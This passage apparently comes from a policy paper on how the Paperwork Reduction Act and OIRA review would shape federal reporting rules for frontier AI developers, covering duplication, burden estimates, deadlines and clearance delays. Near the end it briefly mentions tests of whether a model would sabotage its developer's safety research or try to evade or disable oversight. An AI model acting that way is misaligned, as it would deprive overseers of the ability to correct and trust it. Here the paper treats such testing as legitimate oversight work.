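| Published test results | The system card | Omitted tests and, often, details of attempts and tools | Yes for the scores in the card, no for the rest |
| Results for unreleased internal models | Summaries sent to California | The full results, and a clear right for federal officials to get the summaries | No |
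| Test methods and raw records | The developer's files, or CAISI's for its own tests | Any access without asking the developer | No |

These are judgments about the statute's wording, and OMB has not ruled on any of them. They also cover only duplication. Raw records easily pass that test because almost nobody outside the company has them, but their scarcity doesn't justify collecting them. For example, ten thousand transcripts of a model attacking a test network could still fail the necessity test if the agency had nobody to read them.

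### One report for several agencies

The test could help developers most when several agencies want overlapping information. BIS might ask about training compute for defense planning, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency about hacking tests, and the FTC about harm to children. Each form might be defensible by itself, but together they could make a company describe the same model three times, with three definitions of a training run and three deadlines.

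Agencies have some duty to notice such duplication, because the Act requires them to consult "affected agencies" as well as the public before proposing a collection. An AI agency could also ask companies what they had already told other governments, as the FTC did in 2024. A company that had already sent California a full incident report could then attach it and skip the remaining questions in that section.

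The Act also gives OMB a stronger tool. Section 3509 lets OMB's director choose one agency to collect information for two or more, if that agency can meet their needs adequately and the law allows them to share. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's bill, which became the 1995 Act, kept this section. OMB could have the Commerce Department alone collect frontier AI reports, then pass the cyber results to one agency and the consumer results to another. Developers would then have one form and one set of definitions.

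However, this could leave the other agencies without information they need. As Congress wrote the provision in 1980, an agency covered by the arrangement "may not obtain for itself" information that the collector is responsible for obtaining. Suppose the Commerce Department dropped a question about how well models find software flaws because it had too few staff to read the answers. The cybersecurity agency couldn't send out its own form. It would have to persuade the department to restore the question or OMB to change the arrangement.

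McKernon and colleagues propose a model registry that would work much like a shared report. Developers would register each qualifying model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the training data, the security measures protecting the model, the methods and results of the developer's evaluations, and the compute used in training, retraining and post-training. To limit the work, the registry would consist mainly of information developers already have, follow international standards, and let a company describe only the most capable models in a family.

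The registry is a sensible way to avoid duplication among agencies, since each could consult the same entry. It would be less useful for early warning, because registration comes before release but possibly long after training began, and a model used only for a company's own research might never be registered. McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to be minimal, which makes it easier to defend under the Act, but an agency that needed notice of a training run in progress would still have to justify a separate question.

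There is some precedent for building a collection around a questionnaire that companies already answer. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, sought approval to use a voluntary corporate questionnaire run by the organization CDP. On the question of duplication, its supporting statement on omb.report says that responding to CDP is standard commercial practice for large segments of the market. It also says that companies uncomfortable with a public response could give a private one. If developers agreed on a common format for reporting safety tests, a federal agency could similarly adopt it and let companies submit unpublished details confidentially.

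### Information that a company can withdraw

A developer could also use the duplication test to defeat a reporting rule. Suppose an agency proposes in early 2027 to require test results for every frontier model. Several companies respond by publishing unusually full system cards and arguing in comments to OMB that the information is now accessible to everybody. OMB agrees and strikes the question. A year later competition intensifies, two of the companies cut their cards to a few pages, and the agency has no approved question for obtaining the missing results. A company can reduce its disclosures from one model to the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

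The companies could reasonably object that a request duplicates the cards they had already published. Officials can download a card on the day it appears and keep it, so a developer can't make its contents inaccessible by deleting the page. If the agency later asked for the same scores, it would be requesting information already in its files.

A card that has not yet been published is different, because the statute refers to accessible *information*, and a result that nobody has produced isn't information. The agency can only expect the result, based on the company's habits. A legal duty to publish gives that expectation some support, so a summary that California requires deserves more weight than a voluntary one. But the agency can rely only on what the law requires, not on whatever else companies happen to include. This reading fits the wording well, though a reviewer who favored shorter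 forms could answer that years of consistent publication make access reasonable enough until something changes.

The agency would take longer to respond than that answer implies. It can't make a substantive change to an approved form without further approval from OMB. This normally requires 60 days of public comment at the agency, then at least another 30 while OMB reviews the request. A developer could train, test and release a model in that time. If OMB had formally rejected the question, under the regulation it would reconsider only when the agency supplied "significant new or additional information". A sudden fall in what companies publish should qualify, but the agency would first have to notice and document it.

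Ignoring voluntary publication would also discourage it, because a company that must fill in the whole federal form however much it publishes has less reason to publish. Excusing companies from repeating their public results would encourage publication, which would benefit outside researchers as well as the agency. This matters particularly where the federal report would be confidential, because the public would get nothing from the report itself.

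A conditional question could preserve that reward without making the agency depend on it. The form would list the facts the agency needs about each test, and a developer would either link to where it had published them or supply them directly. OMB would approve the question once, and it would already be in force when a company shortened its card. The agency would still have to specify those facts carefully, because a company could answer a request for "a public description of safety testing" with a link to a single page.

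## The burden test: counting hours and choosing the lightest form

The Act's third test is about saving effort, as when a developer links to a published test result instead of writing it out again. Reports on frontier AI would take few hours by federal standards and cost developers very little compared with training. The more serious harms, such as a leaked trade secret, hardly appear in a count of hours. OMB handles some of them through separate limits on deadlines and confidential data.

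### "Practicable" and "least burdensome"

The statute requires an agency to reduce burden only "to the extent practicable and appropriate", and CustomsMobile's copy of the certification repeats those words. OMB's regulation is stricter, as it is on duplication. Under 5 CFR 1320.5(d)(1), the agency must take every reasonable step to ensure that the collection is the "least burdensome necessary" for the agency to do its job, comply with the law and achieve the program's objectives.

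The difference would matter if an agency wanted a red-team report that took each developer 300 hours and an OIRA reviewer proposed a one-page summary that took 30. Under the statute, the agency could answer that it had already cut everything it sensibly could from the long report. Under the regulation, it would have to explain why the summary wouldn't be enough. If it only wanted to count the models that can attack a network, the summary would probably be enough. If it wanted to decide whether to test a particular model, it would need to know about tools, attempts and safeguards, and the summary wouldn't tell it enough. An agency with a vague objective would struggle to defend the longer form.

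A reviewer might also suggest a signed certification that testing had found nothing dangerous. In the 1995 preamble to its regulations, OMB wrote that the lighter burden of such certifications would be "an important consideration" in its review. But a certification wouldn't show officials how hard the developer had looked or how close the model had come to a dangerous result, so it would be almost useless for deciding which models to test.

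### How agencies count hours

An agency calculates the yearly burden by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{hours a year} = \text{respondents} \times \text{responses a year} \times \text{hours per response}$$

It lists other costs, such as new software, separately. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' 1995 rewrite of the Act requires a "specific, objectively supported estimate" and, where appropriate, a pilot test of the form.

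The federal regulation counts the time companies spend training staff to respond, searching for data and completing the form. It excludes work they would do anyway, if the agency demonstrates that it is usual and customary. This exclusion could be very large for safety evaluations. If a developer spends 5,000 hours red-teaming a model for its own reasons and 300 hours describing the results to the government, the burden is 300 hours. If the government demanded a biological-weapons test that the developer would never have run, the hours spent running it would count too.

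State requirements get similar treatment. Under a provision that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reproduces, a collection shared by a federal agency and a state normally counts as a federal burden, except to the extent that the agency shows the state would require it even without a federal requirement. California began requiring incident reports when no federal rule existed, so a federal agency could easily show this. The agency would then count only the extra time developers needed for the federal version.

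The Federal Register notice of the 2024 proposal didn't explain how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had arrived at its estimate of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies. The estimate was only 1.6 percent of the 308,000 hours in BIS's existing approval, which is presumably why BIS didn't change the approved total. However, BIS had based that approval on surveys that took 8 to 14 hours each. If 15 companies filed every quarter, 5,000 hours would come to 83 hours per filing, about six times the 14-hour maximum.

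The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and inferred that BIS expected each company to spend at most 333 hours a year. But 333 is the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures. If only five companies had to report, the same total would average 1,000 hours each.

The Chamber had a better argument from its members, who thought BIS had underestimated the work. They said a company would have to coordinate the people who manage its computing, build its models, run its red-team tests and forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them. The Chamber offered no estimate of its own. It asked BIS to require annual instead of quarterly reports, and to clarify whether a company had to keep reporting a computing cluster it had already reported.

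The companies that answered the Bureau of Industry and Security's pilot survey could have provided better, objective evidence for the estimate by telling BIS how long the survey took them, but the notice included no such figure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also undervalues companies' time when it converts hours into money. In its 2025 supporting statement, it valued an hour of a respondent's time at $57.78, the hourly pay of a mid-level federal employee, although AI researchers and corporate lawyers cost far more. BIS added 20 percent for overhead to the cost of its own staff but nothing to the companies' costs.

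An invented example with a higher wage shows how much money is involved. Ten developers each send four notices a year, which take 20 hours apiece, and one detailed response, which takes 300 hours:

$$10 \times (4 \times 20 + 300) = 3{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

At $150 an hour, the reports cost $570,000 in total, or $57,000 per developer. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on building models, they add 0.0057 percent to its spending. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, they would add less than 0.06 percent.

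An estimate of hours doesn't settle whether the burden is acceptable. The statute lets agencies set requirements according to respondents' resources, so an agency can reasonably ask more of a company with billions of dollars. But a question whose answers nobody will use isn't worth even an hour. The estimate also leaves out the value of the information collected. Shapiro (2020), a public policy scholar at Rutgers University, points out that cutting paperwork isn't an unambiguous benefit, because agencies use the information to check that companies are complying with regulations.

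The government's costs may be larger than the companies'. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, the Commerce Department's Export Administration unit requested an extra $5.6 million and three positions for fiscal year 2025 to carry out the reporting section of Biden's order. At $150 an hour, the companies' 5,000 hours would cost $750,000, less than a seventh of that request. The comparison is rough because the request also covered work on detecting malicious uses of AI.

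### Costs that don't appear as hours

Mechanick notes that OMB's guidance asks agencies to consider stress and the effort of learning whether a requirement applies, as well as the time it takes to fill in a form, but agencies still count almost nothing except hours. For AI developers, working out what a requirement covers could be a substantial part of the work. A company that doesn't know whether to add reinforcement learning to its pre-training total may spend longer discussing the question with lawyers than completing the rest of the form. Clear counting rules would reduce that work without removing any information from the form.

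A leak could cost a developer much more than the paperwork. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report describes a training method worth $500 million to the company, and that sending it to the government creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing that value. The expected loss is $500,000, almost nine times the $57,000 cost of a year's filings. Nobody knows the real probability, which would depend on how the agency stored the report. Still, an agency could probably help developers more by dropping one question about training methods, which might take an hour to answer, than by cutting 50 hours of routine work.

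Delaying a release could also be expensive. A cautious company might hold a model back until its lawyers had approved the filing, even if the rule didn't require it to wait. If the new model would earn an extra $1 million a day, one day's delay would cost more than 17 years of filings. The agency could prevent this by stating in the rule that companies may release a model before filing, but officials would then have no guarantee of seeing the results before the release.

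The safety staff who write the report may also be testing the next model. If a ten-person red team supplies 200 of the 300 hours needed for the detailed response, that is about 1 percent of its working year. But if the team has to answer within 30 days, the same hours are nearly 12 percent of its time that month, possibly just before a release. An agency could reduce this problem without changing the total hours by letting a company choose its reporting month.

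Lost trade secrets and delayed sales don't fit easily into the statute's definition of burden, but an agency can still discuss them when it explains its choices to OMB. Mechanick advises against a new legal duty for agencies to measure every kind of burden, because they might delay or abandon useful collections while attempting the analysis. That advice fits AI reporting well, since an agency would have to guess how likely a leak is.

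### Limits on frequency, deadlines and confidential data

In section 1320.5(d)(2), OMB lists features it won't approve unless the agency demonstrates that they are necessary "to satisfy statutory requirements or other substantial need". Four of them are likely to affect AI reporting:

- reports more often than once a quarter
- written answers in fewer than 30 days after a company receives the questions
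- a duty to keep most kinds of records for more than three years
- trade secrets or other confidential information, unless the agency has procedures to protect them

BIS required notices quarterly and allowed 30 days for answers, which exactly met the first two limits. Its 14-day deadline for corrections needed a justification. Its seven-day deadline for answering clarifying questions may not have needed one, because OMB's regulations exclude from the definition of "information" non-standardized follow-up questions that clarify answers to an approved collection. BIS could have asked one company what it meant by a "partial success" and required a reply within a week. The exclusion wouldn't have covered a standard second questionnaire for every developer.

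The three-year limit on keeping records could affect a federal version of California's rule that unredacted documents be kept for five years. The agency would have to explain why three years wasn't enough. It might argue that investigators would need the original test records if a model caused harm after several years in use.

#### Annual, quarterly or immediate reports

The Chamber's proposal for annual reports would save less than it seems to. In the invented example, sending one notice a year instead of four cuts the total from 3,800 hours to 3,200. The agency could save the same 600 hours by shortening each detailed response from 300 hours to 240. The Chamber's case would be stronger if every notice led to a new set of detailed questions, because four full responses a year would bring the total to 12,800 hours, and most of the later answers would probably repeat the first. BIS intended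 to spare companies from resubmitting what they had told it in the 2024 survey, so the real figure would have been between 3,800 and 12,800 hours.

Annual notices would also lose most of the early warning. If companies had to report every January 15 on the training runs they planned for the next six months, a company could decide in August to start a run in September and finish it in December. The agency wouldn't hear about the run until January, when the model was already trained. Asking for plans 12 months ahead wouldn't help much, because the company wouldn't have known about the run the previous January.

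Other groups wanted BIS to require more reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked that developers report any unexpected dangerous capability within one week of discovering it. The think tank IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly notices might miss rapid breakthroughs and suggested that BIS request extra reports between them. Each proposal would have exceeded the limits on frequency or deadlines, so BIS would have had to demonstrate a substantial need for it.

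The same problem arises with safety incidents, for which New York's law will allow 72 hours and California's allows 15 days. A federal agency could argue that the 30-day limit doesn't apply to a standing duty, because a company would receive the form long before any incident happened. OMB would more likely consider how much time the company had to write its answer. The easiest solution is for Congress to set the deadline by statute, since the regulation allows a shorter deadline when a statute requires it.

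Without such a statute, the agency could defend a 72-hour deadline by showing what officials would do with the extra time. If someone had stolen a model's weights or was using the model to attack hospitals, a report after 30 days would be too late to warn the targets. A 15-day deadline is harder to defend. An attack in progress calls for a faster report, and if there is no immediate danger, the agency has to explain why it can't wait another two weeks. Its best reason might be that other developers could be about to release models with the same weakness.

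A company also won't usually know the cause of an incident after three days, so if the agency demanded a full analysis by then, it would get guesses. The agency could instead ask for a notice within 72 hours giving the model's name, a short description of what happened, whether the danger was continuing and whom to call. It could then allow at least 30 days for the rest. Only the 72-hour notice would need an exception from the 30-day minimum.

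#### Protecting the answers

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gave BIS a sound legal basis for promising confidentiality. BIS's standard statement also promises to use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request federal records. The Chamber asked for the same protection. But OMB also requires procedures for keeping the information confidential. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, while proposing that companies email their quarterly notices. Those notices could reveal a company's plans six months ahead.

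A more secure system would cost the government more. In 2022 BIS budgeted about $291,000 for each Census Bureau portal it used for a survey. That is a reasonable price for receiving sensitive answers if the alternative is email, although BIS's statement didn't describe the portals' security.

BIS also promises to publish only combined figures, but this gives companies little protection in such a small industry. If two companies reported their training compute and BIS published the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. BIS could instead publish a broad range, or nothing when few companies had answered.

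### Which lighter forms keep the information

Some ways of reducing the hours lose much more information than others. The table below shows the effect of five of them, applied one at a time, on the invented example of 3,800 hours. The calculations use one hour for a "no change" email and assume that linking to existing documents cuts the detailed response from 300 hours to 150.

| Change | Hours a year | What officials lose |
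|---|---|---|
| One notice a year instead of four | 3,200 | Warning of runs planned after the notice |
| One notice when a company schedules a run, plus a yearly "no change" email | 3,210 | A quarterly check that nobody has missed a notice |
| A "no change" email in two of the four quarters | 3,420 | Little, if the form defines a change |
| Links to existing documents | 2,300 | Little, if developers also list unpublished tests |
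| No detailed response from four smaller developers | 2,600 | Those developers' test results |

In this example, which assumes one run per developer, a notice for each scheduled run takes almost the same time as an annual notice. It also reaches officials while they can still prepare to test the model. The yearly email lets them tell whether a company has nothing to report or has forgotten to report. If a company planned more than four runs a year, the agency would have to justify the extra notices, but one notice could cover runs that started close together.

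Replacing some quarterly notices with "no change" emails works only if companies know what counts as a change. A developer might use reinforcement learning to make an existing model much better at hacking without training a new base model. It could then truthfully report no new pre-training run, and officials would miss the most important development of the quarter. The agency should require a full notice after any large new stage of training, or when a model's score on a specified test rises by more than a set amount.

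Of the options in the table, reusing documents saves the most time. The statute encourages it by requiring the agency to make its collection compatible, "to the maximum extent practicable", with the records and reports that companies already produce. For example, a developer could submit the relevant pages of its European technical file and add only what the American agency needed. The main disadvantage is that documents written for different readers are hard to compare, so the form would still need its fixed fields for attempts, tools and safeguards.

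Shorter summaries are riskier. Chaudhry warned that developers commonly report mean or median results, which can hide rare but dangerous ones. If 19 of 20 testers rated a model's help with a weapons task as one on a scale of one to ten, and the other rated it nine, the mean would be 1.4 and the median 1. The summary would look reassuring, but the nine might come from the only tester who knew how to get real help from the model.

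Chaudhry wanted BIS to collect the raw data, the outliers and anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any conflicts of interest. Raw data could reduce the estimated hours, because copying a folder may be quicker than writing a summary. But officials would have far more to read, and anyone who stole the data could learn exactly how to misuse the model. For data that companies can't share, Chaudhry suggested reporting the range and distribution of the results instead. That would reveal the nine in this example and take only minutes to prepare, so it is probably the lightest form that keeps the warning. The agency could then ask that developer about the unusual result.

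Exemptions by company size are less useful in frontier AI than in most industries. BIS often lets small firms give simpler answers to its surveys, but it described all the companies above its AI thresholds as "well-resourced". A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours at the speed used in the earlier example. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, three times the maximum annual revenue of a small business under the standard BIS cited.

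A company with little revenue can still have a very capable model. A startup with $2 billion from investors but no product on sale would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. If a federal agency used the same threshold to excuse companies from reporting test results, it could miss one of the models it most wanted to know about. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would be safer. The agency could also ease the burden on smaller developers, and still get their results, by giving them more time to answer.

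A common form would save time if several agencies wanted overlapping information, though developers would first have to adapt their records. If three agencies each required a 300-hour response every year, a developer would spend 900 hours a year. One combined form might take 400 hours, so even if the developer spent 500 hours adapting its records, it would recover that time in the first year. IAPS suggested that BIS develop reporting standards with companies and outside experts, which could help agencies agree on a common form. The form would still need an open question for unexpected findings.

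## White House review: procedure, delay and record

An agency can wait most of a year to use even a short, well-targeted form. In *Paperwork Reduction Act Efficiencies*, a report for ACUS, Shapiro (2018) found that a collection can take six to nine months from development to OIRA's approval. Mechanick puts the average at nine months. The Act's waiting periods account for about half of that, and the agency's internal reviews for much of the rest.

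### From draft to control number

The office that wants the information drafts its questions and a supporting statement, which responds to 18 standard items on matters such as need, duplication and burden. The agency's chief information officer reviews the draft. The law requires this official to be independent enough of the program to judge the draft fairly. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register and gives the public 60 days to comment.

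After considering the comments, the agency certifies that the form meets the Act's standards, sends it to OIRA and publishes a second notice. OIRA must allow at least 30 days for further comments and decide within 60 days. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3507, it must publish its reasons if it refuses approval or orders a substantive change. It must also make public anything it writes to the agency or to outsiders, such as developers, about the proposal, except classified material. If OIRA misses the deadline, the agency still gets a control number, valid for no more than a year.

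Suppose a Commerce Department office publishes its first notice on March 1, 2027. Comments close on April 30. The office takes two weeks to revise the form, then sends it to OIRA and publishes the second notice on May 14. OIRA has until July 13 to decide, so developers could receive the form in mid-July, four and a half months after the first notice. According to Mechanick, the agency's own layers of review often cause more delay than the public comment periods. Agencies could remove those layers without a change in the law, but they have little incentive to hurry when the Act requires them to wait anyway.

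OIRA can approve a form for up to three years. To renew the approval, the agency must seek public comment again, then apply at least 60 days before the approval expires and explain how it has used the information. Allowing 60 days for comments, it has to start about four months before the expiry date. The regulation *Clearance of collections of information, other than those contained in proposed rules* (eCFR) lets the agency keep using the form while OIRA considers the renewal.

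OIRA can also reopen an approval early if circumstances have changed or the agency's burden estimate was badly wrong. For example, if developers spent 500 hours on a report that the agency had said would take 50, OIRA could review the form again. It can suspend its approval "for good cause" during that review, unless an agency rule specifically requires the collection.

### Reporting duties inside a rule

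An agency that puts a reporting duty in a regulation follows a different procedure. It sends OIRA the proposed rule no later than the day it publishes the rule for comment, and a single 60-day comment period replaces the two notices. OIRA has the same 60 days to file its own public comments. If it files none, it generally can't later disapprove anything the rule specifically requires.

Suppose a proposed rule requires developers to report how many attempts each test result is based on, and OIRA objects. The agency must respond to the objection when it publishes the final rule. Under eCFR's *Clearance of collections of information in proposed rules*, OIRA then has 60 days to disapprove the requirement if it finds that the agency's response was unreasonable and that the requirement is unnecessary. OIRA can also disapprove a requirement that the agency substantially changed without giving OIRA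 60 days' notice before the final rule. An agency that learned of an important new evaluation during the comment period would therefore have to give OIRA that notice before adding it.

A collection required by a rule is harder to undo. OIRA normally has to approve it for the full three years and can't suspend it. If OIRA wants a substantive change at renewal, it must explain why in the Federal Register and instruct the agency to begin a new rulemaking on that change.

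The disadvantage of writing a rule is the extra time it takes. OIRA reviews significant rules twice, before agencies publish the proposed and final versions, and each review can take up to 90 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey of federal regulation, reports that a review typically takes about two and a half months. Two reviews would add about five months to the time the agency spends writing the rule and answering comments. An agency can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, but under the regulations in the eCFR, any reporting duty in such a rule must still go through the ordinary paperwork procedure.

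### What changes in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, then GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 over the next nine months. If an agency had begun drafting a form in response to GPT-4.5, and clearance had taken the average time, all four newer models would have come out before any developer received the questions.

Training methods can also change a great deal during a nine-month clearance. At the rates MIRI estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 8 to 22 in that time. At the older estimated rate, it would fall by a factor of slightly more than two. If a model's score on some measure of ability doubled every four months, it would rise almost fivefold during the clearance and 512-fold over a three-year approval.

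Once an agency has a control number, though, it can use the same form for every model until the approval expires. That may be enough if the form asks about compute and has good rules for counting it. Safety evaluations change more quickly, so questions about them may need revising, and the agency has to send any substantive change to the form back to OIRA.

Some small changes avoid the full procedure. An agency can change a form's appearance without approval if the form still asks for the same information and adds no burden. Other non-substantive changes, such as a slight rewording, need no public comment, but OIRA must confirm that they are non-substantive.

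Suppose a form asks how many attempts a model made at each hacking task, and developers start testing teams of 50 AI agents that share their findings. One company reports a team's work as one attempt, and another reports it as 50. The agency could probably add a sentence saying which count to use and call it a clarification. But suppose the form covers only hacking and biological weapons, and researchers devise a test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research. A question about sabotage would be new, so the agency would have to get it cleared.

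The agency could reduce this problem by organizing the form around types of harm instead of named tests. A question about "attempts to evade or disable oversight" would cover the sabotage test even if nobody had thought of that test when OIRA approved the form. The question would still be specific enough to defend as necessary, unlike a request for all safety information. The agency would need further approval only when a new kind of harm appeared.

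The agency could also learn about new tests while drafting. GAO found in a 2005 study that some agencies consulted up to nine potential respondents individually before submitting a form. Although nine is a small sample of taxpayers, it would include nearly every frontier developer. The agency would have to avoid turning these conversations into a standard questionnaire, which might itself need approval.

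### Emergency and generic clearance

Defenders of the Act can reply that agencies don't always have to wait nine months. In an emergency, an agency head can ask OIRA to approve a collection without the usual comment periods, and OIRA must answer within the time the agency requests. The agency must need the information before the normal process would end, and the information must be essential to its mission. It must also show one of the following:

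- the normal process would probably lead to public harm
- something unanticipated has happened
- the normal process would probably disrupt the collection, or make the agency miss a deadline set by a statute or court

Emergency clearance would work well after a serious incident. If thieves stole one developer's model weights through a flaw in widely used software, an agency could ask every developer within days whether it used the same software. The approval would last up to 180 days from the date OIRA received the request. If the agency also began the normal process on that date and it took four and a half months, the agency could finish before the emergency approval expired. If the process took the average nine months, the agency would have no approved form for the last three months.

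Emergency clearance is harder to use for keeping up with ordinary progress, because new model releases are foreseeable. OIRA officials told Shapiro that agencies often requested it when they had simply failed to plan ahead. An agency might do better to argue that the normal process would disrupt the collection because the training run would end first. That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it would justify an emergency request for almost any question about a run in progress, so OIRA might not accept it more than once or twice.

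Agencies rarely use the emergency procedure. Shapiro found that OIRA received one emergency request in an arbitrarily chosen 30-day period. That period is too short to establish a rate, but the officials he interviewed agreed that such requests were uncommon.

Generic clearance is far more common. Shapiro counted 1,102 surveys cleared under generic approvals in 2017, up from 80 in 2007. The Commerce Department had 14 generic approvals and had cleared 844 surveys under them since 2006. Once OIRA has approved the general plan, it usually reviews each survey within ten working days, and the agency can skip the Federal Register notices.

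In its 2010 guidance, OIRA intended generic approvals for "voluntary, low-burden, and uncontroversial collections". Shapiro found that OIRA would not allow them for collections designed to affect policy. Mandatory red-team reports would be compulsory and controversial, so on a strict reading they shouldn't qualify. But BIS had a generic approval for compulsory industrial surveys and planned to use it for AI reports, so OIRA's practice has been looser than its guidance. An agency that relied on this looser practice would risk OIRA returning to the stricter reading at any time.

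A new AI office could more safely use a generic approval to test its questions, which the guidance specifically lists as a use. The office could ask volunteers a draft question about teams of agents, discover that companies interpreted "attempt" differently, and correct the wording before starting normal clearance. This would improve the form, but the office would still have to wait months before it could require anyone to answer the new question.

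Emergency clearance helps with sudden events, and generic clearance helps with preparing questions. Neither is well suited to the most predictable need in AI reporting, which is updating a mandatory form once or twice a year as tests improve.

### When a commission can overrule OIRA

An independent regulator run by two or more members, such as the FTC, can overrule OIRA by majority vote. The statute lets the regulator cancel OIRA's refusal of all or part of an information collection, and eCFR's *Independent regulatory agency override authority* extends this power to changes and suspensions that OIRA orders. The commission must explain its vote, and OMB must then issue a control number valid for up to three years. Overruling OIRA doesn't save time, because the commission must complete the normal process and wait for OIRA to object before it can vote.

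BIS and CAISI don't have this power, because they belong to the Commerce Department. A new AI regulator in that department wouldn't have it either, unless Congress set it up as an independent commission or gave it the power separately.

In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), which told independent agencies to send their significant rules to OIRA before publishing them. The order doesn't mention these agencies' power to overrule OIRA's paperwork decisions, and it disclaims any effect on authority that agencies have by law. An executive order can't repeal a statute in any case. If the FTC wanted to study 12 AI developers and OIRA refused approval, the commissioners could still vote to go ahead.

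OIRA could, however, object to an entire reporting rule before the FTC published it. The commissioners' vote can undo only a decision about paperwork, so they could overrule OIRA on the reporting form and still lose the rule that required companies to fill it in.

The order also makes it riskier for commissioners to overrule OIRA on a study. It requires OMB to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and report to the president on how well those heads meet them. OMB may also stop these agencies from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows, so commissioners who overruled OIRA could have a valid control number but no money to carry out the study.

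### Does review change anything?

GAO's 2005 study provides the most systematic evidence of how agencies apply the Act's tests. GAO took a random sample of 343 collections from the 8,211 that OMB had approved as of May 2004, and estimated that agencies had certified 98 percent of all collections as meeting every standard. It also examined 12 collections closely, checking whether the agency's file contained the support the law requires for each certification.

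| Standard | Certifications | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the agency's functions | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Avoids unnecessary duplication | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reduces burden as far as practicable | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Office has planned and funded its use of the information | 11 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| All ten standards together | 101 | 35 | 30 | 36 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for AI reporting, which depends on having people to read the results. Nine of the 11 agency files contained nothing about plans or resources for using the information. GAO attributed this to OMB's instructions to agencies, which didn't cover the point. A year later, GAO reported that OMB had updated parts of its guidance, but still thought agencies needed a new approach to reducing burden.

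The agencies' internal reviews didn't reduce the burden of any of the 12 collections. The Labor Department also reported no reductions from its reviews of 175 proposals over nearly two years. The Internal Revenue Service had a separate office that studied a few forms each year in depth, with help from taxpayers and the people who used the data. It reported saving over 200 million hours since 2002 on forms that had already passed the normal review. GAO didn't verify that figure and had criticized the service's method for estimating hours.

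Public comment was also a weak check. GAO estimated that 7 percent of the 60-day notices drew comments, and that agencies consulted the public or other agencies in some additional way for 37 percent of collections. In a 2012 study for ACUS, Shapiro found that 8.7 percent of active collections had received comments when agencies last submitted those collections.

These findings are old, and GAO looked only at collections that OMB had approved. Its sample couldn't include questions that agencies dropped because they expected OIRA to object, or useful surveys they abandoned because clearance would take too long. The study probably misses some of the Act's largest effects, both good and bad.

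Shapiro's 2012 study came closer to measuring what OIRA itself contributes. Using public data and interviews, he estimated that OIRA improved a few hundred of the few thousand collections it reviewed each year, at a cost of $7 million to $10 million a year in officials' time and Federal Register fees. The estimate of improved collections is rough and doesn't show how much they improved. For his 2018 study, he searched OIRA's public database and interviewed six agency clearance officers and a group of OIRA staff. This was enough to identify common complaints but not to measure their frequency.

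Mechanick's 2025 analysis for the Niskanen Center relies on these studies and adds cases in which review clearly helped. In one, OIRA noticed that 95 percent of the vehicle inspection reports filed by truck drivers listed no defects. It worked with the regulator to remove the requirement to file when there was nothing wrong, which let officials concentrate on the reports that did list defects. A similar reviewer might have questioned the repeated "nothing new" emails that BIS wanted from AI developers in 2024.

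Mechanick worked in OIRA's front office and chose these cases to illustrate its strengths, so they don't show how often review succeeds. His view that most reviews achieve little is stronger evidence because he worked there. He describes the costs of delay as probably immense but hard to quantify. Some inspectors general, including the one who oversaw the 2008 bank bailout, complained that the Act kept them from conducting timely audits and investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA)*.

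Government-wide totals of paperwork hours are a poor measure of review. The public spent 9.97 billion hours on federal paperwork in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*. The total rose to 10.34 billion in 2022 and 10.5 billion in 2023, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From cuts to costs*. By the time the 2023 figure came out, a running count had passed 12.1 billion, a record, according to the American Action Forum's *Biden's Paperwork Burden Report Shows Need for Structural Reform*. The Treasury Department, which includes the Internal Revenue Service, accounted for 64 percent of the 2022 hours. The 5,000 hours that BIS expected from AI developers would be about one two-millionth of the 2023 total.

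The totals also don't show how often OIRA refuses a form or makes an agency change it. OMB's *FY 2023 PRA Violations* (2024) counts breaches of the Act, including three each at the Labor and Treasury Departments, but these are failures by agencies rather than refusals by OIRA. Even a count of refusals would omit proposals agencies withdrew after an unfavorable conversation.

OIRA would probably scrutinize AI reports more closely than the average form, but it had only 55 full-time-equivalent employees in fiscal year 2023, down from 90 in 1981. When GAO did its study, agencies were sending OIRA about 3,000 collections a year. That would be about 55 per employee, on top of their work on regulations, statistics and privacy. OIRA might not have anyone who could tell whether a red-team report needed to state the number of attempts.

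### How a president's priorities affect review

The Act doesn't say how OIRA should weigh a lighter burden against more useful information. OIRA is also close to the president. Its administrator normally needs Senate confirmation, but Mark Paoletta, OMB's general counsel, signed the government's 2026 regulatory plan as the official performing the administrator's duties.

Suppose an agency proposes a form requiring quarterly notices of training runs and detailed red-team results. Under a president opposed to AI regulation, OIRA could decide that the agency's planned uses of the information were speculative, that system cards already covered most of the results, and that annual notices would be enough. It could then approve the reduced form for only six months, and the agency would have to start seeking comments on renewal two months after approval. OIRA would have to publish its reasons for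 ordering the changes, but the disclosure rule covers only written communications, so officials could discourage a proposal by telephone without leaving a public record.

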